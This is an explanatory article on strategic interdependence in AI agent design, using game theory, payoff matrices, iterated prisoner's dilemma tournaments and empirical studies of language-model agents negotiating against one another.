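# Strategic interdependence in the design of AI agents

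## What does it mean for one AI agent's success to depend on another's design?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal on someone's behalf. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text, and use tools such as a web browser or a payment account. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) lists shopping, negotiation and product search among the tasks that agents could already perform, if imperfectly. Many such tasks involve another party, who may also have an agent. Strategic interdependence means that the success of one party's agent depends on what the other parties have chosen.

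The success of an agent that tidies a spreadsheet does not depend on another agent's design. The agent removes duplicate rows, puts the dates into one format and flags missing entries. If a competitor buys a better agent for a different spreadsheet, the result is the same.

An agent that haggles over a used bicycle can be judged only in relation to the agent it haggles with. Suppose the seller would rather keep the bicycle than take less than €100, and the buyer would pay up to €200. Any price in between leaves both better off, so the two agents are negotiating over how to divide €100 of gain. The same seller's agent, with the same model and instructions, might get €150 from a buyer's agent that meets it halfway and €125 from one that holds out.

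*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train and grade AI systems against things that do not respond, such as stored text and fixed test sets. Unlike a test set, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt when a model improves. In an invented example from the paper, rival booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up half empty and hundreds of people go without dinner, even though every system does its job. The paper argues that good performance in such settings is a property of all the interacting parties together, not of any one system.

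### Designs first, interaction second

In the bicycle sale, each party first designs an agent by choosing a model, writing the prompt (the agent's instructions), connecting tools, setting a goal, and deciding whether to train the model further. Then the agents bargain.

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants build a pricing algorithm out of simple rules, such as keeping last round's price, setting a fixed price or following the rival's last price. They can test the algorithm in a sandbox before submitting it. Once submitted, it competes against another player's algorithm, and they can no longer adjust it.

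Outside the laboratory, an owner can usually step in, but the choices made beforehand still matter a lot. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) treats a sale as the result of two algorithms following policies that different people or organisations chose. A seller might limit discounts, and a buyer might set a spending cap or demand a minimum gain. Two such policies can fail in combination even when they are worded identically, because each agent applies the rule to its own estimate of the goods' value.

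The bicycle can illustrate Xie's point. Suppose both owners tell their agents to accept any price that leaves them at least half of the gain, and both agents know the seller's minimum of €100. The seller's agent infers from customer data that the buyer values the bicycle at €240, while the buyer's agent estimates €180 from a short chat with the buyer. The seller's agent therefore asks for at least €170, and the buyer's agent will pay at most €140. The sale fails, although both owners wanted it and neither rule looks unreasonable by itself.

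Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (May 2026), claim that choosing agent designs is itself a game, in the economist's sense that each party's result depends on what all of them choose. They call it a "meta-game" to distinguish it from the game the agents then play. They note that most research on multi-agent systems studies how agents behave after deployment. They study the earlier choice of designs and the mediators, such as platforms, that could influence it.

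Earlier papers anticipated this idea. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) distinguished between designing one agent while other users' agents stay fixed and designing several agents jointly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, sketched a two-stage game in which people choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. Madmon and Tennenholtz extend the choice from preferences to anything a designer can vary, including the model and the tools.

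The choice of model can change how an agent behaves in a strategic interaction. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) paired ten openly available models in five classic games. In one of them, Chicken, each player either dares or swerves. Daring is the better choice if the other player swerves, but if both dare, both get their worst result. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. A deployer who moved up one size, from the 3-billion to the 8-billion version, would have replaced an agent that always swerved with one that almost never did.

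The daring version also earned the lowest average of the ten in Chicken, 69.6 out of 100, compared with 87.5 for the smaller model from the same family. The average depends on the opponents in the pool, so it does not show that daring is a worse strategy in general. Daring is the better choice against opponents that always swerve. The models were also small by current standards and exchanged only moves, with no conversation.

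Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) comes closer to ordinary haggling. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude, Anthropic's model, about their tastes, and had an agent trade on their behalf. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. All the agents were versions of Claude, so the experiment cannot show how large the gap between rival companies' models would be.

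Treating the two stages as strictly ordered is a simplification, because a deployer who gets poor deals one month can switch models the next. Mammadli and colleagues let deployers pick a new model every round.

### What a payoff contains

Madmon and Tennenholtz write the result for each party as a payoff function:

$$u_i(a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n)$$

There are $n$ parties, and each party $i$ picks an agent design $a_i$. The value $u_i(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is what party $i$ gains when all these agents meet. In the spreadsheet example, the gain depends only on the owner's own design, so it can be written as $u_i(a_i)$. In the bicycle example, it also depends on the other side's design.

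The payoff is an expected value, averaged over everything that can vary. For example, a language model may bargain differently on two runs with the same prompt, and market conditions change. The payoff can also include costs, such as those of training an agent or of the computation for each negotiation.

Costs can reverse a ranking. Mammadli and colleagues scored their models both ways, using the formula

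$$g = \frac{\hat{v} + \lambda(1 - \hat{c})}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the result in the game and $\hat{c}$ the running cost, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. They set $\lambda$ to 1, which counts the two equally. In a game where two firms decide how much to produce, the large Llama 3.3 70B had the best result before costs, 48.9 out of 100 against 40.4 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. After costs the small model led, by 69.8 to 65.7.

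The notation leaves out the bargaining process and the parties' attitudes to risk. It reduces a whole conversation, including any bluffs and concessions, to a single number, which makes the design stage easy to analyse but hides why a design produced the result it did. Madmon and Tennenholtz also assume that each party cares only about its average payoff, which suits a firm with thousands of small deals better than a person with one bicycle to sell before moving house.

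### Tough or fair: a worked example

Suppose each owner can pick one of two agents. The fair agent proposes to split the gain. The tough agent opens with an extreme offer and concedes little. The numbers here are invented, and we assume for now that the two designs cost the same.

Two fair agents settle on €150, which gives each owner €50 of the gain. When a tough agent meets a fair one they always reach a deal, and the tough agent's owner takes €75 of the €100. When two tough agents meet, four negotiations in ten collapse. The other six end in an even split, so each owner averages 0.6 × €50 = €30. A payoff matrix sets out all four combinations, with the seller's payoff first in each cell:

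| | Buyer picks fair | Buyer picks tough |
|---|---|---|
| Seller picks fair | 50, 50 | 25, 75 |
| Seller picks tough | 75, 25 | 30, 30 |

A best response is the design that earns a party the most, given what the others have picked. The seller's best response is tough whether the buyer picks fair (earning the seller €75 instead of €50) or tough (€30 instead of €25). A design that is a best response whatever the others pick is called a dominant choice. The buyer's position mirrors the seller's, so tough is dominant for both.

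The owners therefore end up in the bottom right cell. It is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of designs in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An owner who switched to fair would drop from €30 to €25. No other cell is an equilibrium, because in each one at least one owner would gain by switching to tough.

Yet both owners would earn €50 if both picked fair. The tough-tough outcome is therefore what economists call Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other outcome leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Social welfare is the sum of the payoffs of everyone counted. Counting only the two owners, it is €60 when both pick tough and €100 in each of the other cells. The €40 difference is the value of the sales that never happen. The two cells with unequal payoffs have the same total as the fair-fair cell because a plain sum doesn't depend on how the money is divided.

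Neither owner has made a mistake. A mutual promise to use fair agents would not help unless something enforced it, because the owner who broke it would collect €75. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Madmon and Tennenholtz build a larger example with the same problem, in which the parties choose models and a tool.

The trap disappears, though, if tough agents fail to agree with each other too often. Let $p$ be the share of negotiations between two tough agents that end in a sale. Each owner then averages $50p$, so tough is the best response to tough only if $50p$ is greater than 25, which requires more than half of those negotiations to succeed. If only 40% succeed, each owner averages €20, and an owner facing a tough agent does better with a fair one. The game is then Chicken, with two equilibria in which one owner chooses a tough agent and the other a fair one, and a third in which both choose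 at random. A price difference can have the same effect. If 60% of negotiations succeed, as in the original example, but a tough agent costs €6 more per negotiation than a fair one, two owners with tough agents net €24 each, less than the €25 either would get by switching to a fair agent.

An owner with a dominant choice doesn't need to know the other side's design to make a decision. In Chicken, that design matters most, but deployers often cannot see it, and in the set-up of Mammadli and colleagues they never do. Madmon and Tennenholtz use the Nash equilibrium as their benchmark prediction for rational parties, but someone selling a bicycle may take whatever agent the website offers.

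### Who earns from the deal, and who from the agent

The buyer and the seller are deployers, meaning that each chooses and configures an agent to act for them. The developer is the company or person that builds and releases the model or agent. There can also be firms between the developer and the deployer. Shahidi and colleagues give the examples of Harvey and Sierra, which customise other developers' models for particular uses.

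Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. That exception would exclude a private bicycle seller, but it makes no economic difference, because the seller's payoff depends on the buyer's agent just as a shop's would.

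A deployer earns from the deals its agent makes, while the agent's developer earns from demand for its agents. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst describes Anthropic earning more as customers deploy more agents for more steps and consumers use more tokens, the small units of text by which developers meter use. Shahidi and colleagues call the demand for agents derived demand, because people pay for an agent to get an outcome rather than for its own sake. An agent that wins better deals should therefore attract more deployers and increase its developer's sales.

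Each step in that chain can fail. Deployers may be unable to tell which agent does better. They may not be free to switch if a marketplace requires them to use the agent it supplies. The developer's income may not depend on use if the agent comes free with advertising or bundled with a phone.

Even where the chain holds, developers and deployers can want different things. In the invented table, both owners choose tough agents, so a company that sells them gains two customers, each of whom makes €30 instead of €50. If the company bills by the token, it earns money from a long negotiation even if nobody buys the bicycle.

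How much each of those customers would pay for an agent depends on which agent the other has. An owner whose counterpart has a fair agent would pay up to €25 extra for a tough one, the difference between €75 and €50. If the counterpart also has a tough agent, the same upgrade is worth only €5. Hadfield and Koh regard it as a distinctive feature of agents as products that a buyer's value for one depends on which agents other buyers have. Agents of one type may instead work better with their own kind, as a telephone becomes more useful when more people own one, while another type may do well by competing against them. A developer's sales can therefore change because of what its rivals' customers deploy, even if its own product stays the same.

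## How can an agent be tested when its score depends on its opponents?

Buyers often compare AI models on a leaderboard, which ranks them by their average score on a shared set of tests. When agents bargain or compete, that average also depends on the opponents in the pool, as it did for the Granite model that nearly always dared in Chicken.

### Tit for Tat and its opponents

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known contest of this kind, a tournament for computer programs that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly (*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1980). In each round, each program either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each scores 3 points, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Researchers from several disciplines sent in 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each program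 played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself, so two programs that always cooperated would each score 600 in their match.

Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per match. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but the prize went to the highest total, and it scored at least 595 against nine of the other programs. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving, and being easy for opponents to figure out.

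The runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, averaged 500. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score of every pairing, which shows how much the result depended on a few opponents. Against a program by Graaskamp, which finished ninth, Tit for Tat scored 597 and the runner-up only 310. Without Graaskamp's program, the runner-up would have won by 514 to 498 with the same code. Axelrod had noticed this and called such entries "kingmakers". The result also depended on the format. Rapoport and colleagues split the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible splits. Tit for Tat won 11% of these tournaments and the runner-up 30%.

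Axelrod then held a second, larger tournament, and Tit for Tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code of the tournament's 63 strategies and reran it 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The field suited Tit for Tat because many entrants had read about the first tournament and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Tit for Tat remained the most frequent winner when Knight and colleagues added up to four newer strategies. But when they added all 209 strategies from a modern library, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Automated training had produced eleven of the fifteen strategies above it.

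An anniversary contest in 2004 showed that an entrant could supply some of its own opponents. The organisers let each researcher enter several programs and added noise, which sometimes changed a move to its opposite. A team from the University of Southampton entered four groups of 28 programs. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains that each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. A program that recognised its group's leader kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round. It defected against outsiders.

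One of the leaders won, 13% ahead of the best program from outside the team. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that the solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy", but the winning leader played tit-for-tat against any program it did not recognise. In the team's own simulations, a leader with four helpers averaged 2.57 points a round and an ordinary Tit for Tat in the same field averaged 2.10, with most of the difference due to the helpers.

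### From pairings to a payoff matrix

Averaging hides which opponents a design does well against. Empirical game-theoretic analysis keeps the result of each pairing and works out which designs people would choose if they responded to those results. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the method back more than twenty years, to researchers studying auctions and markets that were too complicated to solve on paper. It has five steps:

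1. List the designs that each party could pick.
2. Run every combination of designs many times, because chance affects each run.
3. Average each party's payoffs for each combination and enter them in a payoff matrix.
4. Solve the matrix for its Nash equilibria.
5. Check whether different luck in the runs could have produced a different answer.

For the third step, let $a$ be one combination of designs and $N$ the number of runs. The estimated payoff of party $i$ is

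$$\hat{u}_i(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} u_i^{(k)}(a)$$

where $u_i^{(k)}(a)$ is what the party earned in run $k$. The fourth step uses a quantity called regret, which is the most that a party could gain by changing only its own design:

$$\epsilon_i(a) = \max_{a_i'} \hat{u}_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - \hat{u}_i(a)$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the designs of everyone else. In a Nash equilibrium every party's regret is zero. If the largest regret is small, the combination of designs is an approximate equilibrium, which is often all we can show with noisy data.

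### A leaderboard winner that nobody should pick

Suppose the owners in the bicycle sale can choose among three agents. The tough agent is the one from the earlier example. The firm agent asks for slightly more than half of the €100 gain and never accepts less than half. The eager agent takes almost any offer. The table gives invented payoffs in euros for the owner of the agent in each row. These payoffs are the same for buyers and sellers.

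| | Against tough | Against firm | Against eager | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 30 | 35 | 95 | 53.3 |
| Firm | 35 | 50 | 55 | 46.7 |
| Eager | 5 | 45 | 50 | 33.3 |

Two tough agents still earn their owners an average of €30 each. A tough agent and a firm agent reach a deal 70% of the time and split the gain evenly.

The tough agent tops the leaderboard, but the only equilibrium is for both owners to choose firm agents. The firm agent earns more than the eager one against every opponent, so no owner has a reason to choose eager. Economists call such a design dominated. With eager ruled out, each owner will face either a tough or a firm opponent. The firm agent earns more than the tough one in both cases, €35 rather than €30 against a tough opponent and €50 rather than €35 against a firm one. An owner who picked the tough agent because it led the leaderboard would therefore give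 up €15 when facing a firm opponent.

The tough agent's high average comes from the €95 it takes from eager agents. A leaderboard gives every opponent equal weight, whether or not anyone still uses it. If the field contained only firm and eager agents, tough would have the higher average as long as more than about 27% of them were eager. A deployer who knows which agents its counterparts use should therefore weight the columns by their shares, and tough may be the right choice if many of those agents are eager. The equilibrium is instead where choices settle once everyone responds to what the others have picked.

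Sampling noise could change this answer, most easily by reversing the €5 gap between firm and tough against a tough opponent. Each of those negotiations pays €50 or nothing, so the averages vary widely. With 25 runs of each pairing, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its random error) is about €6.70, and the two designs come out in the wrong order almost one time in five. The analyst would then wrongly report a second equilibrium, with two tough agents. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to about €1.10 and the mistake becomes very unlikely.

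Analysts who cannot do more runs can use bootstrapping. They draw at random from the runs they have, recompute the averages, solve the matrix again, and repeat this thousands of times. If one equilibrium turns up in nearly all the resampled matrices, it is probably not due to chance.

Running more simulations does not show how a design left out of the test would perform. An equilibrium among three agent designs shows only that nobody gains by switching to one of the other two. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) describes the usual remedy: solve a small game with the most obvious candidates, use the result to think of new ones, then simulate and solve again. The computation required grows quickly. The bidding study *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (2012) used tens of years of processor time over about six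 months.

### Eleven learning algorithms

In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) applied this kind of analysis to programs that learn to play repeated games. They ran every pairing of 11 algorithms on 600 games, for a total of 72,600 matches, and scaled the rewards to between 0 and 1. The games came from 13 families, including price competition, voting and wars of attrition.

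Two algorithms had the highest plain averages. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how well each of its own moves scores and ignores the opponent's reasoning, averaged 0.714. RV, which shifts gradually towards moves that score well, averaged 0.710. The difference between them was within the noise, and both did significantly better than the other nine algorithms.

Zawadzki and colleagues then imagined two people who each choose an algorithm to play for them. Random play and two versions of an algorithm designed for the worst an opponent could do were dominated, leaving eight of the 11 algorithms. In 90.2% of the resampled matrices, the only equilibrium without randomisation was for both people to choose Q-learning. In the other 9.8%, one chose Q-learning and the other chose "determined", an algorithm that picks the equilibrium with the highest payoff for itself and keeps playing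 its part in it, leaving the opponent to adapt.

RV never appeared in such an equilibrium, despite its near-tie for first place. The best response to RV was a determined algorithm, so if two people had both chosen RV, each would have had a reason to switch. Determined algorithms had a significantly lower average than RV, partly because two of them can keep pursuing incompatible outcomes.

These conclusions depend on the mix of games as well as the list of algorithms. Within single families of games, a pair of determined algorithms was the most common symmetric equilibrium, appearing reliably in seven of the 13 families. One family had 22 equilibria without randomisation, and another had none that persisted under resampling. A deployer who knows what kind of deals an agent will handle therefore needs a matrix for those deals, because an average over many kinds can favour a different design.

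### Bulk buying in a simulated supply chain

The Trading Agent Competition was an annual contest in which research groups entered programs to trade in simulated markets. In the 2003 supply-chain game, six agents at a time ran rival computer manufacturers for 220 simulated days, buying parts from the same suppliers and selling finished PCs. Suppliers charged less when they had more spare capacity, so parts were cheapest on the first day, at half their base price.

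Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, who had built one of the entrants, Deep Maize, analysed the effects of early bulk buying in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*. An agent that ordered in bulk on the first day got cheap parts. It also tied up the suppliers' capacity, which made parts scarcer and more expensive for agents that waited, so each bulk buyer gave the others a stronger reason to buy early too. But bulk buyers committed to their orders before they knew how many PCs customers would want. When demand was low, they had too many parts and drove PC prices down. By the third and last preliminary round, every agent that placed above Deep Maize was buying in bulk on the first day.

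For the second semi-final, the team gave Deep Maize a blocking move. On the first day it asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each part, or 170 days of output. The suppliers reserved their capacity for this order and could not fill later bulk orders. Deep Maize then accepted only the portion available by day 30. Agents in that heat made an average profit of $7.02 million, while agents in the other heat, without Deep Maize, lost an average of $17.51 million.

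Blocking may not explain the difference between the heats, because they also had different entrants and customer demand. Across all the semi-final and final games, agents averaged a profit of $3.97 million with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million without it, but this difference was only marginally significant.

The team therefore ran a controlled version with two variants of Deep Maize that differed only in whether they bought in bulk on the first day. They simulated every mix of the two at least 30 times, with and without a blocking agent, and adjusted the profits for demand. Without blocking, each additional bulk buyer reduced the combined profit of all six agents by an average of $20.9 million. Agents still had a strong incentive to buy in bulk. In the equilibrium where all six follow the same rule, each buys in bulk with a probability of 82% and loses an average of $9.59 million. With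 a blocking agent, there are two such equilibria, with average profits of $5.92 million and $7.01 million.

Regret here is the amount an agent could gain by switching to the better variant. For an agent facing five others that all followed the same rule, it was up to $10.6 million without blocking and at most $0.97 million with blocking.

Finally, Estelle and colleagues added blocking as a third design that any agent could pick. Every equilibrium they found included some blocking, so the forecast based on two designs no longer held. The simulations covered variants of a single agent in one artificial market, and the organisers changed the pricing rule for 2004. Still, the simulations explain why a field of capable agents lost money together, which a ranking of the 2003 entrants could not do.

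### Filling in the matrix for language models

*GLEE* (Games in Language-based Economic Environments; Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to language models, using three types of two-player game. In the bargaining games, the players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with delay. In the negotiation games, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of a product. In the persuasion games, a seller who knows whether a product is good tries to persuade an uninformed buyer to purchase it.

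Each type comes in many configurations, which differ in settings such as the amount of money, the number of rounds, whether players know each other's preferences, and whether they can write messages or only submit structured offers. In one bargaining configuration, for instance, the players have 12 rounds to divide 10,000 and can talk freely. Each round of delay reduces the money's value by 10% for one player and 5% for the other. There are 1,320 configurations in total: 384 for bargaining, 576 for negotiation and 360 for persuasion.

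Shapira and colleagues had 13 models from six developers play each other and themselves. The first and second player have different roles, so 13 models make 169 ordered pairs. The data cover about 80,100 games and 587,000 decisions. For each game, the researchers recorded what each player earned, how efficient the outcome was (for example, whether a worthwhile sale took place), and how fair it was.

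Even this many games leaves most combinations of model pair and configuration untested, because playing each one once would take 223,080 games. Shapira and colleagues therefore used linear regression to estimate results from the settings and the two models involved, so models can be compared even if they played different configurations. More complex statistical methods predicted the results about equally well. The estimates still depend on the assumption that patterns in the games played also hold for the unplayed ones.

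No model was best against every opponent. In bargaining, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest second player on average, but the best first player against it was Mistral Large, which ranked only 11th of 13 as a first player overall. The averages also depend on which configurations the researchers included, and they advise users to choose a mix that resembles their own market.

GLEE compares models, so it cannot show whether a different prompt or tool would have done better. Its data were collected to describe how models behave in economic games, and *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) later used them as payoff estimates for a design game. All 13 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. GLEE is therefore useful as a method for measuring how models do against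 each other, but its rankings do not show which current model to deploy.

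## What happens when agents of unequal strength bargain?

A better bargaining agent can close deals for its owner that would otherwise have failed, which creates value. It can also get better terms in deals that would have happened anyway, which only moves value from one side to the other. Both raise the agent's average score.

If all the deals are alike, an owner's average payoff from a negotiation is

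$$u = q \times s \times G$$

where $q$ is the chance of a deal, $G$ is the total gain from a deal and $s$ is the owner's share of that gain. The other side averages $q(1-s)G$, so the two sides together get $qG$. An agent creates value by raising $q$ or $G$, and moves value by raising $s$.

When two tough agents haggle over the bicycle's €100 gain, 60% of negotiations succeed and each owner averages €30. A buyer's agent that raised the success rate to 80% would bring the buyer and the seller €40 each. An agent that kept the success rate at 60% but took two-thirds of the gain would also bring the buyer €40, while the seller would get only €20. The buyer has no reason to prefer one agent to the other.

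Closing more deals is not always better. If the buyer values the bicycle at less than the seller's minimum, $G$ is negative and a good agent makes no deal.

### Opus and Haiku in an office market

The closest thing to a field test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Anthropic gave each of them $100 to spend and turned each interview into a prompt for an agent. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, and nobody could step in once trading began.

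Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later exchanged the goods. Participants learned only at the end which market was real and how the four differed.

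For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

These price effects transfer value between buyer and seller, dollar for dollar. They would nearly cancel if both sides upgraded from Haiku to Opus, since the two estimates add up to a price increase of only 23 cents.

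Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference that the buyer's model made for the same item, so the pairs were probably trading somewhat different goods. Models were assigned at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic notes that its price estimates would be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities.

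Opus users also closed about 2.07 more deals each than Haiku users. There was only one of each item, so a deal for one agent could be a lost deal for another, and the extra deals may not have created value. If stronger agents enlarged the market, the all-Opus markets should have closed more deals in total than the mixed ones. The four markets closed 782 deals. The real one, which was all-Opus, closed 186, fewer than the average of 199 for the other three, two of which were mixed. These totals are no evidence that stronger agents added trades, but they don't rule it out.

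People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. This ranking is weak evidence, because at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. A few dollars may also matter less to people than which items they get. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Even so, 46% of participants said they would pay for such an agent.

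The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the model, trading with colleagues. One asked for a friendly agent to avoid looking like a haggler. Strangers with more money at stake might instruct their agents differently and try to manipulate other people's agents.

### Weak sellers lose more than weak buyers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget.

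To measure what a weak agent costs its owner, the researchers compared prices on 39 purchases that seven pairings of models all completed at every budget, so any difference in price is money one side gained and the other lost. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, the average price was about $1.42 million, mostly because of the real estate. The price was 1% to 2% higher when a weaker model did the buying and 7% to 14% lower when a weaker model did the selling.

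Zhu and colleagues say that in the worst case, with GPT-3.5 as the seller, the seller earns 14% less. But 14% is the drop in the sale price, and profit falls by more because the seller's costs stay the same. If those costs were $1.1 million, profit would fall by 62%, from about $323,000 to $122,000.

The seller's model mattered more in the wider set of negotiations too. The choice of the buyer's model changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, whereas the choice of the seller's model changed it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. This may be because the haggling started from a known retail price, which the seller mainly had to defend. In Project Deal, where sellers set their own asking prices, a better model was worth about the same to buyers and sellers.

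Zhu and colleagues compared six versions of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers, whether they bargained with other Qwen2.5 versions or with DeepSeek-R1.

The weakest models often closed more deals than the strong ones, but on worse terms. GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had above-average deal rates but thin margins, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. At the lowest budget level, the buyer could spend only 80% of the seller's cost, so any deal had to either exceed the buyer's budget or fall below the seller's cost. The small Qwen model still sold below cost in almost 18.5% of those negotiations.

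### Quantity creates value and payment divides it

In a price negotiation, the agents can create value only by reaching a deal. A contract with more terms also lets them change the size of the gain. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate a supply contract that sets the number of units, $q$, and the total payment, $T$. (Here $q$ is a quantity, no longer a probability.) The seller makes each unit for $30, and the buyer resells it for $60 if there is enough demand, $D$. The expected profits of buyer and seller are

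$$\pi_B = 60\,\mathbb{E}[\min(D,q)] - T, \qquad \pi_S = T - 30q$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\min(D,q)]$ is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell. Adding the two profits gives $60\,\mathbb{E}[\min(D,q)] - 30q$. The payment has dropped out, so the quantity alone determines how much value the contract creates, and the payment determines who gets it.

Only the buyer knows whether demand averages 80 units or 40. Each unsold unit wastes $30 and each missed sale forgoes $30, so the best order equals the average demand. Sellers who made the opening offer proposed about 60 units, which suits neither kind of buyer. The quantity is well worth negotiating. If demand is normally distributed, with the standard deviation of 10 that Liang and Xu used, the best order creates about $2,161 when demand averages 80 units and $961 when it averages 40, and an order of 60 creates about $366 less in either case.

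Stronger models created more value. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the three companies' top models captured 98.9% of the largest possible gain, the middle tier 96.4% and the lowest tier 91.0%. In 19.2% of negotiations, the lowest tier also agreed to contracts that lost one side money, usually because the buyer promised more than it could expect to earn from resale. The top models never did this. Two older models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for most of the money-losing contracts.

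Together, the factors that Liang and Xu varied explain only 7% of the variation in value created. They attribute 66% of that explained variation to a model's tier, so tier accounts for about 5% of the total. Tier is therefore a poor guide to how any one negotiation will go, even though the averages differ clearly between tiers.

When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 negotiated with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the difference in strength mainly affected how they split the gain. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2% of the gain when the seller was GPT-5.2, while a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3% when the seller was GPT-5-mini. The total gain was about the same as when both sides used the same model.

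Strength is harder to define when the models come from different companies. The table shows the buyer's percentage of the gain for each pairing of the three top models. Most of the numbers come directly from Liang and Xu, and the rest follow from their other results.

| Buyer's model | Seller: GPT-5.2 | Seller: Gemini-3-Pro | Seller: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3 | 53.9 | 79.0 |
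| Qwen3-Max | 59.1 | 61.2 | 91.4 |

In Liang and Xu's results, Qwen3-Max got a larger share than either of the other buyers against each of the three sellers, so it is the dominant choice for a buyer who cares only about its share. Liang and Xu instead call Gemini-3-Pro the strongest model when different companies' models meet, because as a buyer it averaged 66.7% against the other two, compared with 60.2% for Qwen3-Max. Those averages cover different sellers. Gemini's includes its negotiations with Qwen3-Max, which gave away more than any other seller, while Qwen's leaves out its negotiations with itself.

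Qwen3-Max was also the worst seller against every buyer, so a firm that used it for both purchasing and sales would have the best of the three models for buying and the worst for selling. If the buyer picks Qwen3-Max, the seller's best response is GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini-3-Pro is only two points and could be due to chance. A buyer in a hurry might also choose a different model, because Qwen3-Max took more rounds than any other model when it bargained with itself.

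### Knowing what the other side wants

Stronger models might win larger shares because they understand their opponents better. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether such understanding helps. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

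When only the seller had the summary, the seller did worse. On a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the ideal contract, the seller's average fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. This happened even though the agents soon identified the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning. Such information should help an agent to trade. For example, a seller who learns that the buyer cares most about the warranty can offer a better one in return for a higher price.

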